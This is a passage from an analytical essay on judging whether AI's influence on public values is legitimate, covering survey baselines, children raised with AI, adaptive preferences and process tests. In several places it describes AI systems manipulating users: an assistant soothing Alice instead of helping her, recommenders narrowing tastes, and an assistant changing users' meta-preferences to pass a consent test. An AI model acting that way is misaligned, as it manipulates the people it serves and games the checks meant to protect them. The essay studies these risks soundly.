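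Even if every piece of work passes its check, the selection may be biased. An AI might find a hundred real contradictions in a person's views and mention only the ten that count against one party. Organisers can reduce this risk by having opposing sides choose the material and by randomising the order in which people see it, so that no single adviser controls what Ana hears last. These precautions would work for a panel with a few dozen arguments, but nobody could check everything an AI left out of a simulation of all humanity.

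Some researchers prefer not to base alignment on idealized preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Reflection would then have less to settle, since people who disagree about how to live may still agree that an assistant should not secretly steer them. In 2025, Zhi-Xuan, Joe Edelman and others proposed "thick" models of value to help AI systems distinguish lasting values from passing preferences.

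These approaches can still be influenced by AI, because the people who negotiate the standards may have asked a chatbot what a good assistant should do. A lasting value may also have come from a chatbot. But negotiators can at least read a rule for assistants, argue about it and change it later, whereas they could not inspect the reasoning of a mind vastly larger than their own.

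## What standing have the values of people raised with AI?

The values of people who grew up with AI should count as much as anyone else's, but their upbringing may not have left them able to question what they learned. They are a hard case for every baseline. Someone who was 40 when OpenAI released ChatGPT could in principle compare their present values with the ones they held before chatbots, but a child who was six at the time has no earlier adult values to compare with or return to.

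In the model by Carroll and colleagues, Bob had a natural self who objected to conspiracy theories before the system changed him, but a child raised with AI has no such earlier self. The 2022 surveys recorded other people's values, and the no-AI counterfactual describes someone with a different childhood. Deliberation and reflection start from the values people already have, and AI may have helped form this generation's values from the beginning.

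Few people raised with AI are adults yet. Those who were 14 when ChatGPT came out are now 18 and had chatbots only for the last years of childhood. Children who started school after its release will reach adulthood in the mid-2030s.

### How many children use AI?

Recent surveys give different totals for children's AI use, partly because they count different things. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's media use, counts any contact with AI, including summaries in search results. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), by the same organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports on chatbots and companions that children use in their free time. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) covers Britain, and EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 28,465 children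 in 19 European countries.

| Survey | Children | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US, aged 9–17 | Any use of AI | 86% (24% daily) |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | US, aged 9–17 | Ever used AI in free time | 65% |
| Ofcom, May 2026 | UK, aged 8–17 | Any use of AI | 56% |
| EU Kids Online, 2025–26 | Europe, aged 10–16 | Regular use of AI tools | About two-thirds |

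The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but 36% of American nine-year-olds have used one or an AI companion, as have 73% of 13-year-olds. Nearly half of American teenagers use AI in their free time at least weekly. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about three in ten use chatbots daily and about one in five get news from them.

Children most often use AI for schoolwork and entertainment, but some other uses have more to do with values. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 49% of children who used AI had asked it for advice about their future or goals, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of those who had discussed feelings or personal problems said they sometimes felt AI understood them better than most people do.

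These figures measure children's contact with AI, not its influence on them. Children who used AI the day before the October survey spent about an hour with it, whereas a typical teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot".

Common Sense Media plans to repeat its March survey with new groups of children and hopes to use the first round as a baseline. That round will be useful for tracking later changes, but it cannot show what children were like before they used AI, because 86% of those surveyed already did.

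### The impressionable years

Many psychologists think that people form their lasting attitudes when they are young. *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1989) tested two versions of this idea on American election surveys that had questioned the same people more than once. Under the "impressionable years" hypothesis, attitudes change easily in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become much harder to change and stay that way. Under the "increasing persistence" hypothesis, people become gradually more resistant to change throughout their lives. The results favoured the impressionable years hypothesis, with those years running roughly from 18 to 25. Visser and Krosnick later found that people become easier to persuade again in old age.

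If young adults are unusually open to influence, a major event at that age should have a lasting effect on them. Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2010), in *Growing Up in a Recession*, looked for such an effect in General Social Survey data from 1972 to 2006. To separate the effect of a recession from that of everything else a generation shares, such as its music, wars and technology, they compared people of the same generation from different parts of the United States. Among people born around 1950, for example, those from New England had lived through a severe regional recession between 18 and 25, while those from the Pacific states had not. A recession counted as severe if the regional economy shrank by more than 3.8% in at least one year.

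People who had lived through a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 supported more government redistribution and had less confidence in public institutions, and the effects lasted. But the survey recorded only where people had lived at 16, which is one reason the researchers chose that age range. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether events at the age of nine matter more or less than later ones.

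Even if AI has a large effect on young people, we can't predict from research on impressionable years which values it will favour. In a wider review, *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs*, Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2025) again conclude that experiences in young adulthood have stronger and more lasting effects. They also find that economic shocks generally move people to the political right, although support for redistribution is usually associated with the left.

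Studies that follow the same adults over time also suggest that early life matters. When Vaisey and Kiley reanalysed the General Social Survey, a model of settled dispositions fitted the data best in 91% of their comparisons on social trust and 89% of those on gender. The survey interviews only adults, so most of these dispositions had probably formed before the first interview. Kiley and Vaisey reported that lasting changes of mind were somewhat more likely among younger people.

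People's values can still change after their upbringing. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* examined 609 survey items from five countries and found that change within individuals was common but generally small.

Researchers do not yet know how AI affects young people's values. Chatbots have been popular for only four years, so nobody could have followed children from their first chatbot well into adulthood. Comparing children across regions, or heavy users with light users, is as difficult as making the same comparisons among adults.

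Opinion surveys don't settle the matter either. Common Sense Media (2026) found that over half of children aged 12 to 17, but under half of parents, think AI will benefit society, but young people might be more hopeful about any new technology. According to CIRCLE (2026), a research centre at Tufts University, recent polls suggest that young Americans are about evenly split between liberal, moderate and conservative views. Such polls don't show how much, if at all, AI influenced those views.

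### How values can change when nobody changes their mind

Even if AI never persuaded a single adult, it could change collective values through cohort replacement. Suppose that 40% of adults think AI systems should decide small court cases. Each year 1.5% of adults die and the same number of people turn 18, so after 20 years 30% of adults are new. If 70% of the new adults hold this view, and 40% of the others still do, then:

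support = 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 40% = 21% + 28% = 49%

Support has risen by 9 points although no one has changed their mind. The calculation assumes that the people who died were as likely to hold the view as those who survived. A study that followed the older adults for all 20 years would find no change in their views, and a rise of less than half a point a year would be hard to detect in annual polls. Generational amnesia could then keep the public from noticing the change.

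AI may not have caused the whole rise. If 55% of the new adults would have held this view without AI, support would have reached 44.5% anyway, and AI would have added the other 4.5 points.

That 55% is hard to estimate because doing so requires separating the effects of a person's age, the events of the time, and the experiences their generation shared when young. As Vaisey (2023) points out in *How common is opinion change*, researchers have only two separate variables with which to estimate these three effects, since a person's age and the survey year determine their year of birth. If 20-year-olds in 2040 like AI judges more than 50-year-olds do, this may be because they grew up with AI, or because they are young, in which case they may grow out of it. Comparing them with the 20-year-olds of 2020 removes the difference in age but adds 20 years of other events.

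### The case for discounting these values

Lena, a hypothetical 22-year-old, has asked an AI assistant for advice since she was seven. She thinks it is reckless to make an important decision without consulting one. Critics might say that developers should give her opinion less weight because she never had a fair chance to form a different view.

One argument for this comes from the philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. People form them without noticing, and do so because the alternatives are out of reach. He thought this made them a poor guide to what would be good for people. Deliberately learning to want what one can have is different, and so is changing one's mind through experience.

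If Lena never learned to trust her own judgment, she may dislike deciding alone because it seems beyond her. One way to check would be to give her plenty of practice at making decisions unaided. If she came to prefer it, her old preference was probably adaptive, meaning that it had adjusted to what she thought she could do. If she went back to the assistant, her choice would at least be based on experience of both.

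Serene Khader's account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), which concerns women who appear to accept their own deprivation, is more demanding. Khader considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up under better conditions. Critics of Lena's preference would therefore have to show that relying on the assistant harms her, perhaps because she no longer confides in anyone else. Showing that AI helped to form the preference wouldn't be enough. Even if they showed harm, Khader treats such preferences as a reason to work out with the people concerned what would improve their lives, not as permission for outsiders to simply override them.

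John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) focuses on how a desire developed, whatever its object. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. This holds only if nothing interfered with their ability to reflect, and if their reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

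Lena might be unusually well placed to apply this test. If the company kept her conversations, she could read 15 years of them, while few people have a transcript of what their parents and teachers told them. She might find that the assistant had praised her whenever she deferred to it, and object to that.

But she would judge her history using the values it gave her, so she might approve of it too easily. Christman's condition about reflection is meant to prevent this, but someone still has to establish whether 15 years of advice weakened her ability to reflect or improved it. She also could not have resisted at age seven, just as other children cannot resist their parents' religion.

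None of these accounts supports discounting a whole generation's values. Many people raised with AI would pass Christman's test, and some people raised without it, for instance in a closed religious sect, would fail. Critics would have to examine individual histories, which no survey of the public could do.

### The case for equal standing

Lena's grandmother did not choose her upbringing either. Her values came from her parents, her school, her church and three television channels, and she may distrust computers because of films she saw as a teenager. If an unchosen upbringing is a reason to discount Lena's opinion, it is also a reason to discount her grandmother's.

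Discounting could also reverse the result. In the example of the AI judges, 45% of adults would be new after 30 years, and support would be 53.5%. If a developer gave each new adult half a vote, support would fall to 48.7%, and the chatbot would follow the view of a minority of adults. This comes close to disenfranchising people because of when they were born, and it would let an older public bind a younger one, as a binding snapshot would. Discounting would also stop having any effect once everyone had grown up with AI, because every vote would be halved.

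Democracies have faced harder cases than people raised with AI. East German schools taught children the government's ideology for decades, and Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that life under that government had a long-lasting effect on East Germans' support for redistribution. Yet in the first election after reunification, in December 1990, an East German's vote counted as much as a West German's.

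Young people also have the most at stake. A 20-year-old can expect to live with today's decisions about AI for roughly 60 years, and a 70-year-old for about 15. This difference is a better argument against giving young people less than an equal say than for giving them more. Taken by itself, it would support giving the 20-year-old four times as many votes, which hardly anyone wants.

The main worry about equal standing is that an AI company could raise its own supporters. If its assistants taught children to depend on them, and the company later surveyed those children as adults on how much they wanted to depend on AI, it would get the answer it had helped produce. This is a serious danger, but discounting Lena's opinion would punish her for what the company did. A government could instead forbid companies to build assistants that encourage dependence, or have someone other than the company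 run the survey.

Researchers can give everyone's values equal standing and still treat their answers as different kinds of evidence. To measure AI's influence, they should report results separately by year of birth and by how much AI people used as children. A developer deciding how its chatbot will behave should still count each person once.

### A right to an open future

Philosophers of education have argued about similar cases for decades, usually with religious parents in place of AI companies. Joel Feinberg proposed a middle position in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). Children can't yet exercise some rights, such as choosing a career or a religion, but adults can violate those rights by removing the choice before the child grows up. Feinberg said adults hold these rights in trust, and that education should leave children with as many opportunities as possible.

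He discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 Supreme Court case in which Amish parents won the right to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The children would be well prepared for life on an Amish farm but badly prepared for most other lives. By the same argument, an AI assistant may influence a child's values, as parents do, but may not leave the child unable to question those values later.

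Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing can keep every option open. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day has less time to become a swimmer, and one who tries a little of everything may never learn what it is like to be devoted to something. William Galston had made a different criticism in 1995. He argued that a liberal state should protect diverse ways of life, including those that place little value on questioning one's beliefs, and that requiring every child to learn self-examination favours one way of life over the others.

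Harry Brighouse's version avoids much of this. He argued that schools should teach children how to examine their values but need not encourage them to do so. An Amish teenager, or Lena, could then keep every value they grew up with, as long as they had the skills to reconsider. This standard requires less of an upbringing than Feinberg's maximum of opportunities, and researchers could at least try to measure those skills. It won't satisfy parents who think the skills themselves weaken faith.

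AI could improve or worsen children's prospects by this standard. A child in a strict household may first learn from a chatbot that other families live differently. But a chatbot may also give a child with thoughtful parents so many ready answers that the child seldom works anything out.

### What would show that people can question their upbringing?

The evidence so far is mixed and mostly about homework. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) surveyed 1,017 American teenagers in the spring. Of those who used AI for schoolwork, 25% sometimes handed in its answers unchanged, and 38% said they came up with fewer ideas of their own because AI was available. Yet when they got stuck, 65% of all the teenagers first tried to solve the problem themselves or asked another person, and only 10% went first to an AI tool.

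Other surveys suggest that many children don't know when to doubt AI. In March, only 35% of American children knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Ofcom found that 40% of British teenagers who use AI would trust a news article written by AI at least as much as one written by a person, while 43% would trust it less. Children in the EU Kids Online survey were better at operating technology than at evaluating what they found. But these surveys don't compare today's teenagers with teenagers of the same age before chatbots, many of whom copied from Wikipedia and believed what they read there. Carelessness about homework may also have little to do with how someone thinks about right and wrong.

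A better test would measure whether people respond to the quality of an argument. Researchers could ask young adults to rate a view they grew up with from 0 to 100, then show each of them an argument against it. Half would see a version that rests on a true factual claim and half a version that rests on a false one, with time to check it but no AI to help. The figures here are invented:

| Group of young adults | Average shift after the true version | Average shift after the false version | Difference |
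|---|---|---|---|
| Able to question what they hear | 12 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| Persuaded by almost anything | 12 points | 12 points | 0 points |
| Persuaded by almost nothing | 1 point | 1 point | 0 points |

The difference matters more than the size of the shift, because a group that changes its mind easily may be no better at questioning its values than one that never does. Researchers could also vary whether an argument appears to come from an AI assistant or a stranger. If a group rejected a false argument from a stranger but accepted it from an assistant, its members would have learned to question people but not AI.

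To test whether AI was responsible, researchers could randomly assign schools either an assistant that supplies answers or one that asks pupils for their reasons and presents opposing views. Comparing young people with older people who grew up without AI would be less useful, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. The design of the assistant probably matters. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Common Sense Media, a general chatbot harmed high school students' learning, while one designed as a tutor avoided the harm. But most pupils in the proposed trial would also use other assistants at home, and researchers would have to wait a decade to measure their adult values.

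Researchers could give the same test to a new group of 18-year-olds every year. Those tested now have had chatbots only since they were about 14, while those tested in the mid-2030s will have had them throughout school. A steady decline in scores would be a reason to investigate, though it could have causes other than chatbots.

If the scores did fall, schools and AI companies would have good reason to change how children use assistants, but giving low scorers less say would still be wrong. Before 1965, officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and a test of whether people's values are their own would give similar power to whoever wrote the questions.

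## Can legitimacy be judged by how values changed, or by several baselines at once?

People can often judge whether a change in values was legitimate by looking at how it happened, without estimating what the public would otherwise have valued. But they still need some idea of the conditions under which people normally make up their minds. Using several baselines shows whether a conclusion depends on which one is used, but someone still has to choose which ones to include.

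The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows why the process matters. Its hidden instruction moved opinion far less than its single open conversation did, so the open conversation looks more worrying when judged against a baseline. Yet a company that secretly told its chatbot to argue against customers' views would wrong them even if it changed hardly anyone's mind. People who knowingly argued with a persuasive chatbot might have no complaint.

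### Who directs the change?

Nora Ammann argues for judging the process by which values change, because the change also alters the standard a person uses to judge the result. Someone who has come to love jazz will be glad of the change, while their earlier self, who found jazz boring, might see no gain. Ammann therefore asks how the change came about, much as political philosophers judge a government's legitimacy by its procedures.

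In Ammann's main example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely, free to stop whenever he likes, and comes to love the music. Elsa also comes to love it, but only after joining a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Since both end up with the same new value, Ammann attributes the difference between the two cases to self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change and could slow, stop or redirect it.

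Most AI influence on public values probably resembles a third case, in which a recommender system shows Finley video after video about jazz until Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, the company designed the feed mainly to make money, and such feeds can encourage compulsive use. Ammann thinks the change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and presents self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete account.

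Ammann gives several reasons for caring about self-determination. Political freedom includes protection from arbitrary power and the ability to shape one's own life. People who want that freedom for themselves have reason to grant it to others, especially if they imagine designing a society without knowing their own place in it. Ammann also borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. This argument should appeal even to someone who cares little about freedom for its own sake.

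Ammann accepts that, on this account, pressing a button that instantly turned everyone against war would normally be illegitimate, however good the result.

### Causing change and obstructing it

One of the two risks Ammann identifies is that AI could change people's values illegitimately. A company that predicts what people want can earn more if those wants become easier to predict. Without anyone intending harm, a personal assistant might improve its predictions by narrowing its owner's tastes until the owner always asks for a burger and fries.

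Micah Carroll, who led the work on Bob and the conspiracy theories, objected in a comment that recommender systems do not necessarily make people more predictable. Most choose whatever has the best chance of getting a click now and cannot plan further ahead. Clickbait may even make people less predictable later. Carroll distinguishes influence that a system has an incentive to cause from influence it causes by accident. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that the pressure can come from the economy in which companies use these systems, even if no single system plans anything.

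The other risk is that AI obstructs legitimate change. Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse". When people turn a value into a score, they focus on what the score measures and stop noticing what it leaves out, as when schools that care about grades neglect curiosity. An AI system that screens job applications by a firm's existing criteria will reject an unusual candidate who might have changed a human recruiter's idea of the job.

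An alignment target is also an explicit statement of values, so a chatbot trained on today's opinions could have this effect on a whole public. Comparing current opinions with old surveys would not reveal it.

As a safeguard, Carroll suggested judging an AI system's actions by the preferences a person would have had without it, as the natural-shifts objective does. Carroll thinks this would at least stop a system from leading people into states of mind that they would have condemned had it not influenced them.

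The safeguard would also forbid some good changes, as Carroll acknowledges. Suppose Nadia grew up in a closed community and, without a chatbot, would have gone on believing that women should not study. She starts asking a chatbot about other people's lives, checks what it tells her, and eventually applies to university. Under Ammann's account, this change would probably be legitimate, because Nadia directed the process and could have stopped. Carroll's safeguard would forbid the chatbot's influence, because Nadia would have disapproved of it if she had never used the chatbot. The safeguard therefore suits systems whose designers cannot tell good influence from bad, but it would be a poor rule for education.

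### Would people approve of how they were changed?

Another test is to ask the people concerned. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of preference that such a test could use. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing one enjoyed exercise. A preference-change preference is about the method by which one's preferences change. For example, someone may be happy for a course of study to change their politics but object to subliminal messages that would lead them to the same views.

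In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) use this idea to criticise counterfactual baselines. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a recommender system got him to like them, his preferences would differ from what they would have been without the system, and he would be pleased. Measuring that difference cannot show whether he welcomes it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should ask permission before showing people something likely to change them, a little like film ratings, which warn viewers in advance.

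Ashton and Franklin also point out that a system could get around the test by changing people's meta-preferences first. For example, an assistant might spend months praising users who let AI "improve" them, and then ask whether it may change their political views. Many users would say yes, and the influence would pass the test because the assistant had already changed which influences they approve of. Meta-preferences seem to be more stable than ordinary preferences, which offers some protection, but Ashton and Franklin say that nobody knows how hard they would be to change.

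Consent has a further limit when applied to a whole public, because a chatbot can ask its users for permission but not the people those users later persuade.

### Would people judge themselves better off?

A third test applies after the influence has happened. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed it in 2008 for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A nudge passes if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves".

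*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) discusses cases in which a nudge creates the preference that is supposed to justify it. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If she had been enrolled in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that instead. Her employer therefore can't use her approval to decide between the plans. Sunstein also recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. Sunstein still thinks it is useful to test whether people judge themselves better off, because the test rules out anything they dislike afterwards. Where it leaves several options, he suggests measuring people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves.

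The problem is worst for decisions that change people deeply, such as becoming a parent. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) call the test indeterminate in such cases because people may be happy with whatever they chose. They first raised the difficulty in 2019.

An AI system could exploit this. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her, and she ends up eating fast food and sincerely content. In Bob's case, a system judged only by his final state of mind would show him conspiracy theories even if it had just one step to act, because influenced Bob gives the result 100 points and natural Bob gives inaction only 10.

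Real conversations suggest that the worry is justified. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In about 0.048% of them, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted view of reality, and in about 0.018% they showed signs of having acted against their own values. Most users who had come to believe things like elaborate conspiracy theories kept believing them, but those who had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them, often to partners or relatives, frequently regretted it, and some said "It wasn't me."

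Users' ratings followed the same pattern. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those in which people had adopted false beliefs got a larger share of positive ratings than average, and those in which people had acted against their values got a much smaller share. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign that someone had acted against their values. But the favourable ratings for false beliefs are a serious problem for any test that relies on people's own verdicts, because the more completely an influence convinces people, the less likely they are to complain about it.

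Asking people both before and after their values change would protect someone who objects in advance, but Pettigrew (2022) shows in *Nudging for changing selves* that this is not enough. In one of his examples, a person without children values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If they adopt a child, they will value parenthood at only 12 and a child-free life at 8. They favour adoption both before and after, although it leads to a life they value far less.

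Pettigrew's solution is to combine the values of a person's present and future selves. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, the totals for that example are:

parenthood = ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

child-free life = ¾ × 120 + ¼ × 120 = 120

Nudging this person towards adoption would therefore fail the test, which seems right. But the weighting allows a very enthusiastic future self to outweigh a reluctant present one. With the same weights, if influenced Bob gave conspiracy theories more than 340 points, their total would exceed the 10 he gives to inaction, despite natural Bob's −100. An AI system could therefore pass the test by making people fanatical enough. Pettigrew allows people to ignore a future self whose values are morally abhorrent, but applying that exception means judging the new values themselves, not only how they came about.

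### Do process tests avoid baselines?

Inspectors can judge some aspects of how values changed without a baseline. An inspector who finds a secret instruction to slant answers about the four-day week can call it deceptive without knowing how many people would support the policy in a society without AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) says that people need meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, the ability to revise their aims, and a say in governing the systems that structure their choices. Inspectors could examine these conditions. For example, they can check today whether users are able to leave.

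Critics can answer that many of these terms are comparative. The list includes whether people "retain" the ability to revise their aims, which means comparing them with an earlier time or with other people. Someone who says that Finley's feed weakened Finley's ability to choose must say whether the comparison is with no feed, a chronological feed, or a radio station whose manager picked the songs. Sharma and colleagues define a distorted value judgment as one that is inauthentic to the person's values. They concede that conversations seldom reveal those values directly, so they mostly measure the potential for distortion.

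The same comparison appears in law. Franklin and colleagues discuss a draft of the European Union's AI Act that prohibited subliminal techniques used to "materially distort" someone's behaviour in a harmful way. The final version, adopted in 2024, also covers deceptive techniques and refers to people taking "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". To apply that phrase, a court has to consider what would have happened without the technique.

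Defenders of process tests might try to replace comparisons with minimum standards. Users would have to know who instructs their chatbot, and be able to find opposing views and switch to another chatbot without losing their records. Whether a chatbot met these standards would not depend on what people did in 2021. But someone still has to set the minimum, and will probably base it on what people ordinarily do. For example, nobody requires voters to read every study of working hours before their opinion counts, because voters have never done that.

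The critics are right that many process tests need a baseline, but it is usually a baseline for conditions, not for values. This helps because researchers can check records to see whether users could switch chatbots in 2024, but not what those users would have thought in a world without chatbots. But normal conditions can change too. If almost everyone came to consult an assistant before making a decision, this would no longer count as dependence under a test based on normal behaviour.

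### Using several baselines at once

If no baseline is right for every purpose, researchers could use several. In the invented example, 55% of adults now support the four-day week. The baselines are 40% from the 2021 survey, 46% from the earlier trend, 48% from the estimate for a society without AI, and 52% from the deliberating citizens. Researchers could combine them in at least three ways.

A cautious developer might act only where all the baselines agree. They disagree on the four-day week, which has majority support only among the deliberating citizens, so the chatbot would take no side. The rule works well for a question such as whether chatbots should secretly campaign for a party. If support for this were below 10% on every baseline, the developer could forbid it without deciding which baseline was best.

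The rule works badly when one baseline contains an old prejudice. If a developer had included the 1958 survey, in which hardly anyone approved of marriage between Black and white people, the baselines would have conflicted and the chatbot could not have treated such marriages as acceptable. Unambiguous desirability has a similar bias towards doing nothing.

Researchers could instead report the range, which for AI's effect is 7 to 15 points. The 3-point gap in endorsement measures something different, so they should report it separately. If a company tells a parliamentary committee that AI raised support by 7 points and its critics say 15, the committee can see from the range that the two sides are using different baselines, and can ask each to defend its choice.

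A range is much less useful to a developer who has to decide what a chatbot will do. The true effect may also lie outside the range, though readers may assume it doesn't. For example, if a recession would have cut support to 36% in a society without AI, AI's real effect would be 19 points, which is above the range. The midpoint of 11 points isn't a best estimate either, because there is no reason to think the three baselines are equally likely to be right.

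Under the last rule, a large gap shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a company wants to train its next chatbot on current opinion. If today's figure is more than 10 points from any baseline, the company has to show that people changed their minds in an acceptable way. If the gap is smaller, anyone who objects has to show that the way they changed was unacceptable. The baselines determine who must produce evidence, and a process test determines whether that evidence is good enough.

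This rule works well when a company has secretly instructed its chatbot to praise the four-day week and support has risen by 15 points. The company has the instructions and training records, which outsiders cannot see, so it makes sense to require it to produce them. The rule works badly when opinion has changed through millions of private conversations that nobody recorded, because neither side can prove much and whoever bears the burden loses, even if most people had good reasons to change their minds. A company that deserves investigation can also escape it if the gap is small, as when its hidden instruction changed few minds. Direct evidence of deception should therefore trigger an inquiry whatever the size of the gap.

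### Who would choose the baselines?

All three rules give power to whoever draws up the list. Leaving out a single baseline can change the result:

| Baselines included | Do they agree on whether a majority supports the policy? | Range for AI's effect | Does the company bear the burden of proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | No | 7 to 15 points | Yes |
| All except the 2021 survey | No | 7 to 9 points | No |
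| All except the deliberating citizens | Yes, a majority does not | 7 to 15 points | Yes |

A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would drop the 2021 survey, and might reasonably argue that it is out of date. An opponent of the four-day week would drop the deliberating citizens, perhaps on the equally reasonable ground that nobody elected them. The chatbot would then treat the policy as lacking majority support, although 55% of the public now favours it.

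Medical researchers deal with a similar temptation by registering, before a trial begins, the outcome they will measure. A regulator could fix the baselines and the threshold before anyone sees the new survey, publish its reasons, and let companies and their critics each propose another baseline. This would make it harder to pick baselines that produce a preferred answer, but the list still would not be neutral, because a regulator that includes a survey from 2021 but not one from 2006 is judging which past opinions matter.
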